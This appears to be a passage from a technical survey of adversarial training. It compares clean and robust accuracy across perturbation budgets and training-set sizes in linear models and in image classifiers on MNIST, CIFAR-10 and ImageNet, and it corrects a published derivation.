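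Networks show a similar trade-off. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained some networks on batches that were half clean and half adversarial, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ordinary training gave 92.2% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Fully adversarial training gave 79.6% clean and 41.9% robust accuracy, and the half-and-half mixture gave 84.7% and 37.6%. Compared with fully adversarial training, the mixture kept about 90% of the robust accuracy and lost about 60% as much clean accuracy, a less favourable trade-off than in the linear example.

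Deep networks also lose both clean and robust accuracy when the training budget is too large. MadryLab's *robustness* library, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues released in 2019, includes CIFAR-10 networks trained at several ℓ2 budgets. The network trained at 0.5 had 90.8% clean accuracy and 82.3% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack with a test budget of 0.25. The one trained at 1.0 had 81.6% and 75.5%, like a linear model shrunk past the end of the Pareto curve. In the infinite-data theory, the best training budget equals the test budget, but here the network trained at 0.5 was slightly more robust at 0.25 than the one trained at 0.25, which had 81.2% robust accuracy.

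### Clean accuracy of networks at several budgets

A linear classifier can lose clean accuracy only if its weight vector changes direction, so that it relies on different features. Shrinking the weights is not enough, because halving every weight halves the scores but leaves their signs, and therefore the predicted labels, unchanged.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, a pixel helps a linear classifier only if its correlation with the label is at least roughly ε. Tsipras and colleagues observed this effect in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. The adversarially trained classifier put no weight on pixels below a threshold of this kind, while the ordinary one used even very weakly correlated pixels. A larger budget raises the threshold and excludes pixels that are more strongly correlated with the label. In classification, this is a separate reason for clean accuracy to fall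 slowly at first and then faster, though the exact shape of the decline depends on how the useful information is spread over the pixels.

Comparing the shapes of curves of clean accuracy against budget requires families of networks that differ in little except budget. The last column below gives the percentage points of clean accuracy lost per unit of budget between each budget and the next. A unit is 0.1 for the ℓ∞ budgets on MNIST, 1/255 for the other ℓ∞ budgets, and 1 for ℓ2 budgets.

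| Networks | Training budgets | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 99.31, 99.36, 98.99, 97.37 | −0.05, 0.37, 1.62 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 92.20, 89.64, 86.54, 79.57 | 1.3, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0, 0.08, 0.31, 1.25 | 92.20, 91.77, 88.38, 75.75 | 5.5, 14.4, 13.4 |
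| MadryLab, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 95.25, 92.77, 90.83, 81.62 | 9.9, 7.8, 18.4 |
| MadryLab, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0, 4/255, 8/255 | 76.13, 62.42, 47.91 | 3.4, 3.6 |

MNIST fits the prediction well. Clean accuracy is nearly flat at first, rising slightly, and then drops more steeply with each increase in the budget. The CIFAR-10 families also lose accuracy faster at larger budgets than at the smallest ones, with one reversal in each ℓ2 family. On ImageNet, clean accuracy falls almost linearly as the budget grows.

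In a larger family of ImageNet models, the curve of clean accuracy against perturbation budget bends in the opposite direction from the linear models' prediction. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports clean accuracy for several architectures, each trained with a fixed 90-epoch procedure. These are its results for ℓ∞ budgets.

| Architecture | 0 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
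|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 66.13% | 63.46% | 59.63% | 52.49% | 42.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 73.73% | 72.05% | 69.10% | 63.86% | 54.53% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 76.97% | 75.82% | 74.65% | 72.35% | 68.41% | 60.82% |

ResNet-18 loses 7.3 points of clean accuracy per 1/255 of perturbation budget over the first interval and 2.6 over the last. The rate falls from 4.1 to 2.3 for ResNet-50 and from 2.3 to 1.9 for the wide network. In the linear model, the rate grows until the weights reach zero. The networks lose accuracy more slowly at larger budgets even though their accuracy is still well above chance.

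Part of the mismatch arises because even the smallest ℓ∞ budget, 0.5/255, is past the range where clean accuracy stays nearly flat. An ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 coordinates, so a perturbation within that budget can have Euclidean length 0.76. The same paper also trained at much smaller ℓ2 budgets, and at a budget of 0.05 ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell only from 75.80% to 75.59%.

That doesn't explain why accuracy falls more slowly at larger budgets, which also happens for ℓ2. ResNet-50 lost 5.5 points of accuracy per unit of ℓ2 budget between 0.5 and 1, but only 3.4 points per unit between 3 and 5. One possible reason is that the training attack took only three steps at every budget, so it may have fallen further short of the worst case as the budget grew. Another is that some classes of image may depend on fine detail and others on coarse shape. The first group could then lose its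 accuracy at small budgets and have less to lose at larger ones, which would make the average curve bend differently from the curve for any one class. These experiments don't directly test either explanation.

Training details also affect clean accuracy. At 8/255, MadryLab's ImageNet ResNet-50 has 47.9% clean accuracy, and the ResNet-50 in the second table has 54.5%. MadryLab notes that it used standard training hyperparameters without tuning them. A gap of almost seven points between two networks with the same architecture and nominal budget is large enough to change which way a curve bends, so I would give little weight to small differences in slope.

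### Collapse at large budgets

In the regression model, the weights reach exactly zero at a finite budget. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves the matching result for multiclass linear classifiers with cross-entropy loss. Above some budget, zero weights minimize the adversarial training loss, so the classifier gives the same output for every input.

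The proof requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover deep networks, but Liu and colleagues found similar behaviour in them. During the first 2,000 updates of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, larger budgets produced smaller gradients, and the weights stayed near their starting values. Some runs ended in a constant classifier. In a ReLU network, this can happen when every unit in one layer outputs zero for every training image. Later layers then receive no information about the input, so no perturbation can change the output, and earlier layers receive no gradient. These "dead" layers appeared mostly in narrow networks at large budgets.

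A network stuck in this state resembles the zero solution of the linear model, but the cause can be quite different. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) showed that networks often have a better solution available, which the linear model does not. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial training from random weights failed above a budget of about 0.35. But a network trained at 0.3 and then for five more epochs at 0.4 reached 98% clean and 90% robust accuracy at 0.4. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not work.

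On MNIST, collapse is also unavoidable at a budget of 0.5, because an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey and leave no digit to recognize. Ordinary adversarial training failed well below this budget. Shaeiri and colleagues nevertheless obtained a network with 80% accuracy at 0.5 under the attack used in training. Stronger attacks cut this to between 14% and 20%, so the apparent success came from a weak attack.

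On CIFAR-10, the same method gave 75% clean and 32% robust accuracy at 16/255, and 33% clean and 16% robust accuracy at 32/255, where guessing would give 10%. MadryLab's network had 87% clean accuracy at 8/255. Together, these figures suggest that clean accuracy falls faster at large budgets, as the linear model predicts. The larger-budget networks had only five epochs of further training, without data augmentation, so the training may account for some of the drop.

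Optimization difficulties can also reduce clean accuracy at ordinary budgets. Liu and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, once with a constant budget and once with one that grew from zero over the early epochs. The gradual schedule lowered clean error from 28.3% to 23.6% and left robust error at about 56%. The same change barely affected clean error for a ResNet-18. Some of the clean accuracy lost in networks therefore depends on the path training takes, an effect with no counterpart in a convex linear problem.

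### Whether the tradeoff is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues built a classification task to prove that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with infinite data. The label is +1 or −1, and one feature equals it 95% of the time. The other $d$ features are only weakly correlated with the label. Each is Gaussian with unit variance and mean η times the label, where η is about $3/\sqrt d$. Averaging these weak features predicts the label with over 99% accuracy. But an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2η reverses the mean of every weak feature, so the average then predicts the wrong label.

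"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" studies a task with one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weakly predictive features. It proves that if an attack can reverse the weak features' correlation with the label, any classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean inputs is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both, as long as the attack is too small to flip that feature.

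The conflict depends on that strong feature being unreliable. If it always equalled the label, one classifier could have perfect clean and robust accuracy. Label noise has the same effect in regression. With $\sigma = 0$, the formulas above give $c = 1$ for every budget up to $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy in that range. When labels are noisy, the true weights leave residuals that the attack can enlarge, and shrinking the weights reduces the damage. Without noise, shrinking the weights creates residuals that the true weights would not leave. Whether the linear tradeoff applies to photographs therefore depends partly on how far the image determines the label.

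*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four image datasets, images of different classes lie much further apart than the perturbation budgets used in experiments. If every pair of differently labelled images is more than $2r$ apart, an image perturbed by less than $r$ is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is then both accurate and robust, and the paper proves that rounding a function that changes slowly around the data gives such a classifier.

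This shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. The construction uses the distance from an image to an entire class, including images nobody has collected, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Classes that are separated in a finite dataset also may not be separated among all possible photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise finds that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

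If limited data causes much of the loss in clean accuracy, extra data should reduce it. Javanmard and colleagues cite 2019 work by Raghunathan and colleagues, which suggests that the conflict between accuracy and robustness may come from too few samples and that unlabeled data can ease it in some cases. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, trained with unlabeled data, at 59.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. MadryLab's network, trained at the same budget, had 53.3% under a 100-step PGD attack, usually a weaker test. The architectures differ, so unlabeled data may not explain the whole difference.

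The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the model. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, training with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lowered clean accuracy by 24 points for a ResNet-18 and by 13 points for a ResNet-50 four times the usual width. The data and budget were the same, so the task alone can't explain all of the ResNet-18's loss.

By 2024, adversarially trained networks had much higher clean and robust accuracy than the early ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a large network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images from a generative model. It reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. MadryLab's earlier network has 87.0% clean accuracy at that budget. Because the newer network does better on both measures,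 the earlier one must have been some distance from the best achievable tradeoff. The linear theory allows for this, since linear models trained on limited data also fall short of the best tradeoff. The newer network's clean accuracy is still about six points below that of the best ordinary classifiers, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at close to 100%, and it's unclear how much of that gap more data could close.

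### Attacks that change what an image shows

All of these comparisons assume that a perturbed image keeps its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked images and rated their confidence. The three people then classified the clean versions.

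On average, the people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones. If they had labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be about 90%, which is roughly where the paper's extrapolation of network performance levels off.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. The rest showed no clear object of the right class.

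This is compatible with the finding that image classes are well separated, because two real photographs of different classes can be far apart in pixel values while a perturbed copy of one already looks like the other class to a person. But it weakens the argument that a perfectly robust classifier would be desirable, since such a classifier would have to keep labeling an image a horse after it had stopped looking like one to people. Preliminary results in the same paper indicate that the attacks used in training also create invalid images. These images act like mislabeled examples, and label noise produces the tradeoff at small budgets in linear regression.

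The study was small, its participants knew the research, and the cutoff for a valid image was a judgment call. Even if its results are right, invalid images explain only part of the networks' shortfall. Removing them raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and raises the estimate for people to 96.5%.

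## Small and large training sets: when adversarial training helps or hurts

With unlimited data, shrinking the weights can only raise clean error. With few examples, ordinary training also fits the noise in the labels, and shrinking the weights toward zero can bring them closer to the true weights. The third prediction is therefore that, at the same sample size, adversarial training should have lower clean error than ordinary training when $n/p$ is small and higher when $n/p$ is large.

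### The reversal in linear regression

Ordinary training in the regression model is least squares with no penalty. When $n$ exceeds $p$, its clean error is $\sigma^2 n/(n-p)$. With unit noise this is 2 at $n/p = 2$ and 1.11 at $n/p = 10$, while the true weights have an error of 1. The excess over 1 is variance, which arises because the learned weights depend on the label noise in the training set. Shrinking the weights reduces this variance but adds bias, because it also shrinks the part of the weights that was correct.

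Javanmard and colleagues calculated what a small budget does to the error. Writing $\rho$ for $n/p$, they found that for $\rho > 1$

$$R(\varepsilon) \approx \frac{\sigma^2\rho}{\rho-1} - 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\sigma^3\rho^{3/2}}{(\rho-1)^2\sqrt{\sigma^2+V^2(\rho-1)}}\;\varepsilon.$$

With unit signal and noise, as ε rises from zero, clean error initially falls by about 3.2 per unit of ε at $\rho = 2$, but by only 0.2 at $\rho = 10$. Near $\rho = 1$, the least-squares error becomes very large, and a little adversarial training reduces it sharply. Below $\rho = 1$, clean error also falls as ε rises from zero to moderate values.

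The slope is negative at every finite $\rho$ above 1, so a small enough budget always helps a little. The range of budgets that help changes with more data. At $\rho = 10$ the curve is nearly flat at zero and starts to climb at about $\varepsilon = 0.15$.

The clean errors below come from solving the limiting equations numerically for unit signal and noise. At $n/p = 0.5$, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and the least-squares column gives the error for the shortest one.

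| $n/p$ | Least squares | Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | Adversarial, best ε | Ridge, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The best budget is about 1.4 for the smallest sample (top row), 0.5 for the middle one and 0.1 for the largest (bottom row). A budget of 0.5 is therefore too weak for the smallest sample and too strong for the largest. On the smallest sample, a model trained with that budget still has a higher error than one that predicts zero for every input, whose error is 2.

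### Against a tuned ridge penalty

Least squares without a penalty is a weak baseline when data are scarce. In this example, ridge regression with the best penalty has a clean error of $1 + \tfrac12\big(\sqrt{\rho^2+4}-\rho\big)$. Adversarial training at its best budget gets within 0.01 of this error but never below it.

In this model, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget can reduce clean error, but not below that of ridge regression with a tuned penalty. If the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, tuned ridge regression has the lowest average error of any method in high dimensions. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget treats all directions alike, so its error is the same whichever direction the true weights take. That error therefore equals its average, which can't be lower than ridge's.

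Ridge regression can even provide the robustness here. With unlimited data, ridge and adversarial training both return a shrunken copy of $\theta_0$, so raising the ridge penalty traces out the same Pareto curve as adversarial training. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget can beat ridge if few of the true weights are nonzero, but then the fair comparison is with the Lasso, which it closely resembles.

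As in linear models, adversarial training may outperform ordinary training of a deep network on a small dataset only because the ordinary network had too little regularization. The two standard ways to add regularization are weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, and data augmentation, such as random crops and flips of the training images.

### Networks trained on few images

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes such as dogs and birds. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on the other two. The gain shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. The paper plots accuracy against training set size but doesn't state the sizes at which the effect reverses.

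This is the reversal that the regression model predicts, and Javanmard and colleagues cite it as such. The full MNIST training set also provides weak evidence that the range of helpful budgets may narrow without vanishing as the training set grows. With all 60,000 images, a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 had 99.41% clean accuracy, against 99.31% for the ordinary network, a difference of only ten test images. A network trained at a budget of 2.5 had 97.79%.

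Tsipras and colleagues also suggest that an ordinary classifier trained on little data can learn from chance correlations. In $N$ tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about $\sqrt N$. Similarly, in $N$ training images, a pixel unrelated to the label typically has a chance correlation with it of about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.1 for 100 images and 0.01 for 10,000. An ordinary linear classifier uses such pixels, whereas adversarial training discards pixels whose correlation with the label is below a threshold. This removes many of the chance correlations when $N$ is small, but when $N$ is large, most of the weak correlations it removes are real.

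In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) found a different pattern on CIFAR-10. They trained wide residual networks on 1,250 to 50,000 images, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. Adversarial training raised clean error, but by less as the training set grew, and they extrapolated that enough data would eliminate the increase. The one exception was at about 100 images, where the adversarially trained network sometimes did slightly better, though both kinds of network were very inaccurate.

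The two papers may be compatible if adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 only at around 100 images. But over most of the range of training set sizes, the CIFAR-10 results would then contradict the regression model, because more data turns a gain into a loss in the model but made a loss smaller on CIFAR-10.

Their MNIST results agree with half of the prediction. A small convolutional network trained adversarially at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 had lower clean error than an ordinary one. The difference was largest on the smallest training sets, which had as few as 120 images. With more images, both networks reached the same low error, and the predicted loss of clean accuracy never appeared. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss that Tsipras and colleagues saw to poor starting weights, which had kept adversarial training from converging. A different initialization removed the loss without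 changing robust accuracy.

That dispute also affects the evidence on budgets, because the drop at a budget of 0.3 is the steepest part of the MNIST curve that closely fitted the linear prediction. If the drop comes from unfinished optimization, the MNIST curve is much weaker evidence for an accelerating loss.

Neither paper reports tuning weight decay or using data augmentation for the ordinary networks in these comparisons. Adversarial training could therefore have helped on MNIST because those networks had too little regularization, just as it can beat unpenalized least squares in a linear model.

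A newer result from particle physics has a similar limitation. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) deliberately cut the training sets of two classifiers until they had too little data, then added up to one adversarial example per clean example. Performance on clean test data rose in every run, by about one percentage point on average. For one of the tasks, identifying Higgs boson events, there was room to improve only when the training set was much smaller than the one available. Adding a fixed set of adversarial examples is also a milder procedure than perturbing every input afresh throughout training.

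### Attacks that carry information about the task

Adversarial training can still outperform a tuned penalty if the attack provides correct information that the penalty doesn't. The attack provides no such information in Gaussian regression, because the correct output changes when the input moves along $\theta_0$. For photographs, researchers usually assume that small perturbations leave the correct label unchanged.

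Raghunathan and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem with this property. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly above or below a whole number. The correct output depends only on the nearest whole number, so a perturbation never changes it. They fitted smooth curves made of cubic pieces, with a penalty on curvature, and chose the best penalty separately for ordinary and adversarial training at each sample size.

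In one version, the correct output is zero everywhere and the training labels are noisy. An ordinary fit to a few points can be a straight line with the wrong slope, which the curvature penalty does not correct. Adversarial training also requires the curve to be level around each training point, which cancels much of the noise. Adversarial training had lower clean error than ordinary training, most clearly on small samples, even with the penalty tuned for both methods. Without label noise the advantage disappears, because either method can learn the correct function from one example.

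In the other version, the correct output rises by one at each whole number. A straight line passes through nearly all the data and is easy to learn, but a robust curve must be level around each point, so it has to be a staircase. With few examples, the learner gets many of the steps wrong, and adversarial training has higher clean error than ordinary training. With enough examples, it learns all the steps, and the clean error of adversarial training eventually falls below that of ordinary training. This is the reverse of the order in Gaussian regression, and it happens without any label noise.

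Both versions are convex problems, so getting stuck during optimization can't explain the results. The results suggest that adversarial training helps with small training sets when the robust answer is also simple, and hurts when it is more complicated than the non-robust answer. The curves for MNIST go in the same direction as those for the flat problem, and the curves for CIFAR-10 in the same direction as those for the staircase, but nobody measured how complicated the robust answer is for either dataset.

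### When adversarial training raises robust error

All of these comparisons concern clean error. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved that when data is scarce, adversarial training can increase clean error without improving robustness.

The linear classification problem has labels $y = \pm1$ and inputs with $d$ coordinates. The first coordinate equals $yr/2$, so its sign gives the label. The others are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so an attack never reverses its sign. A classifier that uses only the sign of this coordinate is therefore perfectly accurate and robust.

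When $n < d-1$, the noise coordinates can also separate the training examples by themselves. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin they achieve, which is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ when $d$ is much larger than $n$. Logistic regression run to convergence finds the classifier with the largest overall margin. Its weights are proportional to

$$\big(r-2\varepsilon,\; 2\gamma u\big),$$

where $u$ is a unit vector in the noise coordinates. Adversarial training moves every training point a distance ε toward the boundary along the signal coordinate. That coordinate then contributes less to the margin, so the classifier relies on it less, while the weights on noise don't shrink with it. For a test budget $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$, robust accuracy is

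$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(r-2\varepsilon)(r-2\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{4\sigma\gamma}\right),$$

which falls as the training budget ε rises, for every test budget below $r/2$. Setting $\varepsilon_{\text{test}} = 0$ shows that clean accuracy falls too.

For example, when $d = 1000$, $n = 50$, $r = 12$ and $\sigma = 1$, $\gamma$ is about 4.4. Under a test budget of 4, the ordinary classifier has a robust error of about 0.3%, and the classifier adversarially trained at that budget has about 18%. Fewer examples make $\gamma$ larger and widen the gap, until ordinary training also fails to find the signal.

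Clarysse and colleagues then looked for the same effect in image classifiers, using attacks aimed at the object in the picture. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could black out any 2 × 2 square of pixels. With 500 training images, 50 per class, adversarial training raised both errors for every architecture they compared.

| Network | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, adversarial | Robust error, ordinary | Robust error, adversarial |
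|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 44% | 52% | 64% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | 45% | 53% | 62% | 68% |
| VGG-11 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| VGG-16 | 41% | 50% | 60% | 65% |

Adversarial training made the networks' predictions more stable. For VGG-11, it reduced the share of test images on which the attack changed the prediction from 43% to 34%. But the network made so many more mistakes on clean images that its robust error rose. With enough training images, adversarial training lowered robust error.

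The second dataset, Waterbirds, contains images of water birds and land birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the attacker could darken or brighten the bird. Adversarial training raised robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. When the attacker could instead apply motion blur to the bird, adversarial training hurt with 20 images but helped with 50.

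Clarysse and colleagues used much stronger baselines for ordinary training than the earlier experiments did. They chose the learning rate and weight decay to minimize robust error on held-out data, separately for each method on CIFAR-10, where they also used random crops and flips. In the table, ordinary training did best with 100 to 300 times as much weight decay as adversarial training, possibly because adversarial training already supplies some of the regularization. On Waterbirds, early stopping narrowed the gap but did not close it. With 20 images and the lighting attack, robust error was still 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training.

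I put more weight on these results than on the MNIST gains for judging whether adversarial training is useful regularization, although these results involve a different kind of attack. A direct test would repeat the small-sample MNIST experiments and tune weight decay for the ordinary network.

### Noise and the direction of the attack

When there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, adversarial training lowers clean error in the regression model of Javanmard and colleagues but raises it in the classification model of Clarysse and colleagues. Both results hold because the models differ in label noise and in the directions in which the attacker can perturb the input.

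In regression, the benefit of adversarial training comes from label noise. The small-budget formula contains a factor of $\sigma^3$, so the initial gain vanishes when $\sigma$ is zero. Without noise, adversarial training also gains nothing below $n/p = 1$, because the best ridge penalty is then zero and the exact fit with the smallest norm is already the best available. The classification model has no label noise for adversarial training to suppress.

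Adversarial training hurts in classification because of the direction of the attack. In regression, an ℓ2 attacker perturbs inputs along the fitted weights, which mix true signal with fitted noise, so the resulting penalty shrinks both. In classification, the attacker perturbs inputs only along the true signal, so the penalty applies to the one weight the classifier should keep.

Giving that attacker an ordinary ℓ2 budget removes the harm. The attack then reduces the margin of every unit-length weight vector by the same amount, ε, so the same vector still has the largest margin and adversarial training changes nothing. The harm returns with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The best ℓ1 attack changes only the coordinate with the largest weight, and Clarysse and colleagues proved that this is the signal coordinate when the signal is strong enough.

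They also tested the role of direction on CIFAR-10. Their training attack tried a few promising positions for the black square, and they varied the number. Trying more positions should cover the informative part of the object more often. With 500 training images, the more thorough search made predictions more stable, but it raised clean error by more than it improved stability, so robust error rose. For attacks like these, a weaker training attack produced a more robust network, the opposite of what happens in catastrophic overfitting.

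## What more training data does to an adversarially trained model

The fourth of the six predictions is that, under a strong enough attack, extra training data raises an adversarially trained model's clean error. Another theoretical result is that a robust classifier needs many more examples than an accurate one, which would make extra data especially valuable. Both can be true, because the prediction concerns the clean error of a model trained against attacks of a fixed strength, while the other result concerns the best achievable robust error. The published proof of the prediction contains a mistake, and only part of the prediction holds once the mistake is corrected.

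### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions. Each input is $y\theta^\star$ plus noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label. The mean vector $\theta^\star$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and σ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. One training example is then enough for ordinary classification. A linear classifier whose weight vector is that example times its label has at most 1% clean error, because many small agreements with the true mean add up across coordinates while the noise largely cancels.

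An $\ell_\infty$ attack can lower this classifier's score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, that sum is mostly noise. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. While noise still dominates the weights, the attack subtracts roughly $0.8\,\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$ from a signal of size $d$. The signal exceeds this loss once $n$ is greater than about $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, a threshold that grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ when $\sigma$ is at its upper limit.

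For example, when $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 6$, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and the mean vector has entries of ±1, one training example gives about 99.7% clean accuracy but only 28% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is about 69% with two training examples, 97% with four and almost 100% with ten.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples is enough for budgets up to 1/4, and that with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing under attack. When data are scarce, the best estimate of $\theta^\star$ has small entries. If every entry is below $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. Nobody who has seen only those training examples can then tell the two classes apart. This attack uses a single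 perturbation per class, so it works against every classifier trained on the same data.

The penalty also depends on the data and the type of model. In a second task, every input coordinate is either +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes any ℓ∞ attack below 1, so a classifier that rounds its inputs again needs only one example. A linear classifier can't round its inputs, and it still needs roughly $\sqrt d$ examples for attacks small enough for it to withstand. Schmidt and colleagues tested rounding on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, by adding a fixed thresholding layer at the front of the network. This substantially reduced the number of images needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

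The penalty can also be much larger than $\sqrt d$. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* constructs a task in which the label is an arbitrary function of $d-1$ coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the last coordinate is a tiny copy of the label. An ordinary classifier reads the last coordinate, but a robust one must learn the label for each of the $2^{d-1}$ combinations of the other coordinates separately, so the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with $d$.

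Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. As the SVHN training set grew, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. A wide residual network trained on all of CIFAR-10's training images correctly classified nearly every attacked training image, but its test accuracy was 87% on clean images and 47% on attacked ones.

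These learning curves agree in sign with the Gaussian theorem, but they don't test its $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ rate. They also provide little evidence about the clean error of an adversarially trained network. For each test budget and training-set size, the curves show the best result over several training budgets and network sizes, and the best clean accuracy usually came from a network trained without an attack.

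### When more data raises clean error

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) also used Gaussian classes, but they held the training budget fixed and tracked the clean loss. Their loss is linear, $-y\langle w,x\rangle$, so they kept every weight between $-W$ and $W$ to stop it from falling without limit. They described three regimes, depending on how ε compares with the signal μ, the mean of each coordinate in the positive class.

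- Under a weak attack, with ε well below μ, every additional example lowers the clean loss.
- Under a medium attack, with ε slightly below μ, the clean loss falls, rises and falls again. The rise lasts longer as ε approaches μ, without limit.
- Under a strong attack, with ε at or above μ, the clean loss may fall briefly but then rises with every additional example.

The one-dimensional case, with signal 1 and noise 2, shows where the regimes come from. The training data affect the result only through $u$, the average of $y_ix_i$, which is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation $2/\sqrt n$. With $W = 1$, ordinary training gives the weight $\mathrm{sign}(u)$, and the published formula for adversarial training gives $\mathrm{sign}(u-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u))$. The adversarially trained weight has the wrong sign when $u$ is between 0 and $\varepsilon$ or below $-\varepsilon$.

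As the number of training examples $n$ grows, $u$ settles near 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $u$ ends up above $\varepsilon$, and the share of training sets that give a wrong-signed weight falls from 32% with one example to 2% with 64. At $\varepsilon = 1.5$, $u$ ends up between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and the share rises from 40% to 98%. The medium regime appears at $\varepsilon = 0.9$, where the share is 34% with one example, 33% with four, 40% with 16 and 34% with 64, and keeps falling after that.

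The formula is wrong when $u$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) derives it by maximizing $uw - \varepsilon|w|$, the negative of the robust training loss. At $u = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, a weight of 1 gives an objective value of −0.5, a weight of 0 gives 0, and a weight of −1 gives −2.5. The formula selects −1, the worst of the three. The derivation simplifies the expression by showing that a nonzero weight must have the same sign as $u$, but its last step allows weights of the opposite sign. The correct solution is $\mathrm{sign}(u)$ when $|u|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ and zero otherwise.

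The table compares the clean losses that follow from the published formula and from the correct solution. A loss of −1 means the weight always has the right sign, and +1 means it always has the wrong one.

| Budget ε | Solution | $n=1$ | $n=4$ | $n=16$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Published | −0.36 | −0.57 | −0.73 | −0.95 |
| 0.5 | Correct | −0.37 | −0.62 | −0.84 | −0.98 |
| 0.9 | Published | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
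| 0.9 | Correct | −0.35 | −0.51 | −0.58 | −0.66 |
| 1.5 | Published | −0.21 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | Correct | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.16 | −0.02 |

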